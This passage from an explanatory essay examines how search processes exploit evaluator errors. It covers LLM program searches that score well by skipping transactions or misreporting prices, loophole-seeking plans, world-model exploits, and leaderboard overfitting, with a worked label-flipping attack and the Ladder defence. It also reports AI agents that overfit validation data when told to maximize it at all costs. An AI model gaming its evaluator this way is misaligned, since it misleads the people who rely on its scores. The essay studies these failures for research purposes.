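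Other exploits would be practically impossible to find without knowledge of programming. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes people's experiences with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system. One user said that it invented a new type of list with a different definition of length. Before each search, a second agent checked the user's evaluator for loopholes that the developers had already encountered. It caught many common ones, but new exploits still often appeared during the search.

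The same knowledge can make exploits rarer, since a model trained on a lot of working code mostly proposes sensible programs. Which effect is stronger depends on the evaluator. The puzzle writer's false comments are an unfavourable case, because the writer and the labeller were both language models, and ordinary English was enough to mislead the labeller.

### How much adaptive search adds

In a companion paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the same team compared evolution with independent sampling. For each task, a language model wrote 8,000 programs from the task description alone. An evolutionary proposal used about 5.7 times as many tokens as an independent sample, because its prompt included the current program and part of the archive. Most earlier comparisons gave both methods the same number of programs, so evolution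 got several times as much compute.

The table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best score from sampling when both use the same number of tokens, after the researchers removed exploits. The ranges cover the three evolutionary methods. Cloudcast involves sending data cheaply between cloud regions, PRISM involves serving requests to language models, and Heilbronn involves placing points in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle.

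| Model | Task | Evolution relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Heilbronn | 1.23–1.28 |
| GPT-5 mini | Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 |
| GPT-5 mini | Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 |
| GPT-5 mini | Transactions | 1.02–1.04 |
| GPT-5 mini | PRISM | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heilbronn | 1.17–1.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Circle packing | 1.01–1.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cloudcast | 1.53–1.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Transactions | 1.15–1.25 |
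| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PRISM | 1.06–1.15 |

These gains are small next to the linear example, in which 101 adaptive queries achieved what would take $10^{23}$ independent draws. One reason is that good scores are close to a ceiling in some tasks. In circle packing, no method can beat 2.636 by more than about 9%. Another is that the language model already knows many standard algorithms, so a fresh sample is often nearly as good as an edited program. An edit also tests one idea at a time, rather than measuring slopes in many directions and combining them. The comparison probably understates evolution's advantage somewhat, because it stopped when the pool of samples ran out. At that point, evolution was still improving and sampling had almost levelled off.

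AdaEvolve appeared to beat sampling on the transaction task by a factor of 5.06, but the factor fell to 1.02 after the researchers removed the exploits. The original ratio implies that the best independently sampled program scored about 4,200, so apparently none of the 8,000 samples used the exploit.

The runs produced too few exploits to show that adaptive search is better at finding them. Across the three methods, 3 of 120 runs ended with a program that left out transactions, or about one discovery per 8,000 proposals. If independent samples found exploits at the same rate, a pool of 8,000 would still contain none 37% of the time.

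Evolution differs in that it keeps building on an exploit after finding it. As a result, more than a third of all candidates in the worst run had the exploit's score. If a planner acts only on the winner, a single exploit misleads it as easily as a thousand copies would. But the copies use up search budget that might have led to a better program without the exploit, and they leave fewer good alternatives if someone later rejects the winner.

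In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) offer a comparison in which the loopholes were known in advance. They took 32 real sets of rules, removed the amendments that had closed loopholes, and asked a language model for plans that would score well under the older rules. A second language model simulated each plan's results and scored them. The first model saw the rules and the scoring criteria but not how the simulator worked.

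The evolutionary baseline, which had the language model combine and alter earlier plans, matched 43.4% of the known loopholes with its first successful strategy. Best-of-$n$ matched 33.8%. Over the full budget, the two methods matched nearly the same share, 53.4% and 53.8% respectively. Training the proposer on its scores raised the share to 61.3%, which suggests that training helped more than recombining plans.

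These loopholes are errors in the rules, and the simulator may have scored the plans quite accurately by the rules as written. To check this, Liu's team had the proposer predict which of two plans would score higher, and its predictions were unreliable. They take this as evidence that the plans exploited the rules rather than quirks of the simulator. The evolved plans were also rated less feasible than the trained proposer's, averaging 1.9 out of 4 against 2.8. Some of the apparent new loopholes probably depended on invented details.

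### Planning inside a learned model

Some planners use a learned model to predict what their actions will do, which adds a second source of error. Such a planner can choose an action because the model mispredicts its consequences, even if the evaluator would rate the real consequences correctly.

Dharna and colleagues describe an early example from Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 work with the video game Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber trained one network to compress each frame and another to predict the next, then trained a small controller entirely inside this imitation of the game. They used CMA-ES, a method that compares controllers by score alone. The resulting controller moved in a way that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting and made half-formed fireballs disappear. This scored well in the imitation, but moving that way doesn't have the same effect in the real game. The controller also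 received the predicting network's internal state, which a player of the real game never sees and which made the network easier to manipulate.

Planning many steps ahead makes small errors more dangerous. Suppose a model predicts a vehicle's position with an error of one centimetre per step. If the errors point forwards and backwards at random, they add up to about 7 centimetres over 50 steps, because most of them cancel. A trajectory optimizer searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome. If it can find a sequence in which every error moves the predicted vehicle towards the goal, the errors add up to 50 centimetres. White-box attacks on images add up small changes in the same way.

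The total is far larger if the system magnifies earlier errors. If each step enlarges the existing error by 10%, 50 aligned errors of one centimetre add up to

$$\frac{1.1^{50}-1}{0.1} \approx 1{,}164 \text{ centimetres},$$

or nearly 12 metres. Over ten steps the same calculation gives only 16 centimetres. This is a good reason to plan over short distances, carry out the first few actions, observe where the vehicle really is, and plan again. Replanning keeps the errors from accumulating, but it doesn't repair the model. If the model wrongly predicts that the vehicle can drive through a hedge, each new plan may send it back into the hedge.

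Designers can also train several models on different parts of the data and penalize plans on which the models' predictions disagree. This helps when the models have learned different mistakes, but they may well agree on a mistake if they all lack the same data, for example because nobody recorded a vehicle hitting a hedge.

### Designs chosen from old measurements

In offline model-based optimization, engineers train a model on a fixed set of past designs and their measured results, then search for the new design with the highest predicted result. They can't test any designs until the search ends, so they can't use new results to correct the model during the search.

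A small example shows how the predicted result can rise while the real one falls. Suppose that adding $x$ percent of some ingredient gives an alloy a strength of

$$V(x) = 100 + 12x - 2x^2 ,$$

which peaks at 3%. The engineers don't know this formula. They have measured strengths of 100, 110 and 116 at 0%, 1% and 2%, and the straight line that fits these points best is $S(x) = 100.7 + 8x$. It is never off by more than about 1.3 at the measured points.

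| Ingredient | Predicted strength | Real strength |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 116.7 | 116 |
| 3% | 124.7 | 118 |
| 5% | 140.7 | 110 |
| 10% | 180.7 | 20 |

If the search is allowed to add as much as 10%, it will pick 10%, the worst option in the table. It can get there in a single change, so limiting the number of queries would hardly help.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with distance from the data. With a penalty of $\lambda(x-2)^2$ for anything above 2%, the search picks $x = 2 + 4/\lambda$. A $\lambda$ of 4 gives 3%, the best alloy, but a $\lambda$ of 0.5 leads back to 10%. An engineer can't tell from the old measurements which setting is right, because the penalty is zero at all of them. A cautious engineer can choose a large $\lambda$ and stay near 2%, which in this example gives up only two points of strength.

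Another remedy is to fit several models and trust the lowest prediction for each alloy. Suppose we add a curve with a squared term to the straight line. The curve fits the three measurements perfectly and happens to be the true formula. The lower of the two predictions then peaks at 3%, and the search finds the best alloy. But if both models had been straight lines, their errors would have been almost the same, and the search would still have chosen 10%.

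Sometimes the easiest remedy is to make one new measurement. Testing the 10% alloy would reveal the error at once and produce only one weak sample. This doesn't work for plans whose failures do serious damage or take years to appear.

### Errors that AlphaZero's search avoids

AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself, is the best counterexample to the idea that a strong search will find whatever errors its evaluator has. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win from each position, and a tree search uses both to choose a move.

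Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on games simple enough that they knew the correct result of each position they checked. It learned to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but in about 4% of legal positions its estimate of the result was almost as wrong as possible: it rated a win as a near-certain loss, or the reverse. The worst errors were in positions it had rarely or never visited during training.

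To look for such errors in larger games, the researchers made trained programs play 100,000 games, always choosing the move with the lowest rating. They found 10,241 badly misjudged endgame positions in tic-tac-toe on a four-by-four board and 52,768 in Connect Four. The evaluator was the same as in normal play, but choosing moves this way led to positions that the search normally avoids.

The way AlphaZero trains explains much of this. If the network overrates a position, the search favors moves that lead to it, the program loses more often than expected, and training on those results lowers the estimate. The search avoids positions that the network underrates, so those mistakes can last. Over time, training should therefore remove overestimates and leave underestimates. Grupen's team gives an example of an underrated position, in which the network picks a winning move but predicts a loss.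 However, their totals combine both kinds of error, so they don't show how strong this effect is.

AlphaZero's errors get corrected only because every training game ends with a true result. The engineers with the old alloy data get no such results during their search. AlphaZero's remaining errors also matter more when an opponent helps choose the positions, as the one trained against KataGo did.

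Grupen and colleagues reduced the errors by sometimes letting the value estimate choose the move during training, so that its mistakes affected the games the program trained on. They also added rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions, choosing the copy on which the network's outputs were least consistent. On the misjudged positions from the two larger games, the average error fell by 55% and 45%. The games and networks were small, so the exact figures may not carry over to a program such as KataGo.

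### How often searches find exploits

We can't estimate how common exploits are from published anecdotes, because they seldom include the number of similar searches that found none. A scheduler that simply got better is less interesting to write about. The 26 accounts in *AI Finds A Way* are consistent with exploits turning up in one search in ten or one in ten thousand.

Oved and colleagues give some of the few usable counts. They checked the best program from nearly every run with GPT-5 mini, with 120 runs per task.

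| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Answering 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Transactions | Leaving out transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Sending no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Misreporting the price | 2 of 113 |
| Circle packing | No known exploit | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | No known exploit | 0 of 120 |

For PRISM, the logs recorded how many requests each program answered, so the researchers could exclude the 22 bad programs before comparing methods. The evaluators for circle packing and Heilbronn check the finished result themselves. There were no exploits in 240 runs on those two tasks, so their combined true exploit rate is probably below about 1.2%.

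But Ishibashi's agents scored above $10^{10}$ on the same task, circle packing. The goal was the same, so the difference must come from the evaluator's checks, from what the agents could read and do, or from the model. The choice of model can matter by itself. When Oved's team repeated the transaction task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs they checked scheduled every transaction.

The counts could also be too low, because people tend to investigate scores that look impossible. A program that skips 297 of 300 transactions and quadruples the record looks suspicious. One of OpenEvolve's programs left out only about 45 transactions and scored 4,973, roughly 13% above the best complete schedule. That score could easily be mistaken for a modest improvement.

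## Test-set leaderboards: deliberate attack and ordinary use

Machine learning competitions make it easier to tell a real improvement from an error in the score. Contestants submit labels for a set of unlabelled examples and see what share they got right. On Kaggle, the most widely used competition platform, this public score covers only part of the test set. After the deadline, the organisers use the remaining, private labels to decide the winner. The public score is the evaluator, accuracy on fresh data is the true value, and the private labels give a good estimate of that accuracy.

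Researchers have studied these leaderboards under deliberate attack and in ordinary use. In both cases contestants see only scores and try to raise them, but the attacks produce far larger errors.

### An attack that never looks at the data

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a simple attack on a competition with two possible labels. The contestant submits many random lists of labels and keeps those that score at least half. The final entry gives each example the label that most of the kept lists gave it.

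A variant flips every label in the low-scoring lists instead of dropping them. Suppose there are 10,000 hidden public labels. A random list gets 50% of them right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so a typical list is about 0.4 points above or below 50%. Flipping the low scorers puts them above 50% too. After 1,000 submissions, the contestant has 1,000 lists that are each right about 50.4% of the time. On any one example, about 504 of the 1,000 votes are correct on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. With $k$ submissions and $n$ labels, the majority is right with probability

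$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right) = \Phi(0.252) \approx 0.60 ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The final entry therefore scores about 60%. On the private examples it is still right only 50% of the time, because those labels never affected a score. All ten points are evaluator error.

The table compares this with other ways to spend about 1,000 submissions on the same 10,000 labels. True accuracy is 50% in every row.

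| Method | Public score |
|---|---|
| Keep the best random list | 51.6% |
| Change one label at a time and see whether the score rises | 55% |
| Majority vote, dropping low scorers | 57% |
| Majority vote, flipping low scorers | 60% |

The vote beats the best single list so clearly because each correct label adds the same amount to the score, whatever the other labels are. Small gains from many random directions therefore add up, as they do when an attacker estimates a gradient.

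Blum and Hardt tested their version of the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The public score rose well above chance, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. The attacker did not need to know which labels were public.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt also proposed a defence, the Ladder mechanism. It reports a new, rounded score only when a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point, the contestant in the example usually can't tell a list that scores 50.4% from one that scores 49.6%, and so has almost no information to use in the vote.

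Rounding alone would be a weaker defense, because a contestant could keep testing small changes at the same threshold. Under the Ladder, each reported improvement raises the threshold, so the contestant gets at most one success at each level. If they flip a random group of labels in their best list and keep the change whenever the Ladder reports an improvement, going from 50% to 51% takes about 40 submissions, even with well-chosen group sizes. The next percentage point takes about 4,000, and the one after that about 250,000.

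The proof relies on a counting argument like the one for yes-or-no queries. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by a margin $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times, which limits how many different histories a contestant can see. With a suitable margin, the error of the best reported score is at most on the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3} .$$

It therefore grows very slowly with the number of submissions, whereas the voting attack gains on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$ when contestants see every score.

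The guarantee is loose for small test sets. With 10,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, even the best margin guarantees only an error below about 16 percentage points. The Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's experiment, where a modified attack gained no more than expected from the luckiest of the random lists. The version they tested sets its margin from how much the two submissions' results differ across examples. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo competition, this version produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary scores.

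Other attacks get around the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes one in which the contestant watches for jumps in the reported score and identifies the input feature responsible for each. The attack found ten features that matched randomly shuffled answers by chance, and a model built from them strongly overfitted the public labels. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that a contestant could open a new account for every submission, since a new account has no previous best to beat. A planner that runs many separate searches and pools their scores would defeat the Ladder in the same way.

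### What ordinary contestants did

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification competitions, nearly all of which split the test data randomly. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap was mostly within two percentage points and was positive about as often as negative. Five competitions had larger gaps, but each had a tiny test set, data from only a few people or a non-random split.

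Overfitting would matter most among the best entries. In one insurance competition, contestants made 24,532 submissions against 59,657 public labels, and the public scores of the top tenth exceeded their private scores by about one point. A flipping attack with as many submissions and as many binary labels would gain about 20 points. This comparison favors the attack, because the real submissions came from many teams that presumably did not pool their scores.

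There was probably some overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues found more large gaps than their model of pure chance predicted, especially among the top submissions. But similar models can also produce clusters of such gaps, and with large test sets even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

One case falls between ordinary use and attack. In a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, a team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team ranked first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the final one. Eighth was still near the top of nearly 2,000 participants, so most of the team's public score must have reflected real performance.

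### Rebuilt test sets

Academic benchmarks usually have no private labels, so researchers can tune their models against the same test images for years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

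Later models' advantage over earlier ones grew on the new images. It should have shrunk if they had improved mainly by fitting the old test images, which suggests that severe overfitting does not explain the drop in accuracy. Each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the ranking barely changed. On ImageNet, the old network AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

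Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they selected images that more human annotators had matched to the label, the drop on ImageNet turned into a gain of about two points. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) remeasured the annotators' agreement and corrected for a statistical bias in how the images had been matched. That left only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained.

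Some of the remainder could still be overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the test set might have raised every model's score by about the same amount, which would not affect the ranking or the slope.

### Why they overfitted so little

Blum and Hardt suggest that many analysts use a test set as if a Ladder were reporting the scores. If they check only whether a new model clearly beats their best one and ignore the exact scores of models that don't, they discard most of the information an attacker would use.

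Similarity between submitted models also limits overfitting to the test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. When models fail on the same images, the chance selection of test images tends to raise or lower their scores together, so luck has less effect on which model scores highest. For two equally accurate models, this agreement reduces the typical chance difference between their scores by about 37%.

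Mania and colleagues calculate that when models are similar, about four times as many can share a test set with the same accuracy guarantee. This figure assumes that nobody uses earlier scores to choose later models. They also derive a bound for when people do, but it requires the models to be much more similar.

Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, model how analysts use past scores. An analyst's knowledge $h_t$ changes with each new answer $a_{t-1}$ according to

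$$h_t = \psi_t(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) .$$

A "progressive" analyst gradually forgets. If two such analysts start a step with different knowledge and get the same answer, the difference between them shrinks to at most $\lambda$ times its previous size, where $\lambda < 1$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, less than 1% of the difference remains after 50 steps. A "conservative" analyst gives new answers less and less weight. Zrnic and Hardt prove that, for both types, a suitable way of answering queries limits the error to logarithmic growth in the number of queries, as long as the rate of forgetting or of discounting new answers stays fixed.

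The voting attack fits neither description because it gives the earliest scores as much weight as the latest. Some ordinary optimization programs do fit, including gradient descent in certain settings, so the protection doesn't depend on people forgetting earlier scores.

Another explanation is that contestants submit only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ ways to label 10,000 examples, but a contestant normally submits the output of a model trained on real examples with a standard method. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to choose between this explanation and the informal Ladder, and several of these explanations could be true at once.

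### Choosing among private entries

On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before Llama 4 was released. Publishing only the best version is best-of-$n$ selection, with the votes as the evaluator.

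In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that such figures depend on how much variation the simulation assumes. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the effect disappears as new votes come in.

A rough calculation supports the smaller figure for luck alone. With 3,000 votes each, 50 identical versions would have scores with a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best would score about 14 points too high. Singh's team submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1,069 and 1,052. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

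Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. Some of that difference may be real, meaning that voters on the site would keep preferring the first version. Arena sees helping companies find such versions as a benefit. Singh and colleagues worry that what wins votes there may differ from general quality. When they trained a model on more data from the site, its win rate on a related automated test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objects that the automated test has only 500 fixed prompts and no human votes, so it doesn't show a gain on the leaderboard.

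Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy published in April 2026, still lets companies test several private versions of a model. If a company releases a model after anonymous testing, its score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This corrects for lucky votes, but not for a difference between what voters like and what is useful elsewhere, because the new votes have the same bias.

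### AI agents as contestants

Language-model agents now do some of the work that human contestants did. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models for eight tasks while reusing a validation set (held-back examples for comparing models). Agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. This feedback is a one-bit version of the Ladder, and with 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, it guarantees an error below about 4.7 percentage points.

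In another experiment, a second agent summarized the winning method in at most 32 tokens. A new agent with no access to the validation set then rebuilt the model from that summary and largely matched its performance. Thirty-two tokens can't hold the details of thousands of validation examples, so the gains must have come mostly from methods that work in general.

The outcome changed when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the validation result at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result was more than 10% better on validation data than on data held back from the agents. These gains disappeared when a new agent rebuilt the models from short notes. Because the agents could read the data, this experiment doesn't show what they would do if they had the same instruction but saw only scores.

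The ordinary runs were also a mild test, because even a deliberate flipping attack would gain only about three points with 50 submissions and 5,000 two-way labels.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested longer searches in *AIRA2*. In simulated Kaggle contests, earlier research agents' medal rates were 9 to 13 percentage points higher when researchers picked the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score. Hambardzumyan's team hid the labels from their agent, scored every candidate on the same examples and kept a separate set for the final choice. The agent's average percentile rank then rose from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72. The team concluded that the earlier problem was mostly noisy evaluation, such as random differences in how programs split the data, rather than memorized examples.

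### How far this reassures about planners

The leaderboard results show that a search can rely heavily on a score for years without mainly exploiting the score's errors, but that this depends greatly on what the search can change. A program that altered one label at a time and kept every improvement would reach a public score of 100% after about 10,000 submissions, while its true accuracy on the private examples stayed near 50%. This would happen even if the person running it didn't know about the voting attack or intend to cheat. Contestants avoided this largely because they changed training methods instead of individual answers, and had reasons besides the score to expect those methods to work.

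A factory planner has similar protection if it chooses among established scheduling rules, but much less if it can rearrange every job separately and keep whatever raises the score. A stronger optimizer may move from the first kind of search to the second if its designers reward only the score. We can learn little about that case from the records of human contestants.

Most of these studies also measure only the evaluator error that comes from scoring on a limited sample. Any flaw in how Kaggle's organisers collected the data or defined success affects both the public and private labels, so an entry that exploits it does well on both. Checking a factory schedule with a second evaluator trained on the same kinds of records would expose lucky scores but probably not missing inspections.

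The Ladder has the same limitation. It hides small errors that a search could add together, but an exploit that raises the score by 20 points in one step easily exceeds the margin. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a benchmark with an error of this kind. It times small programs for graphics chips on a fixed test input, so an agent can write a program that runs fast on that input but fails or slows down on others. Reporting fewer scores would not fix this, but testing on new inputs of different sizes probably would.
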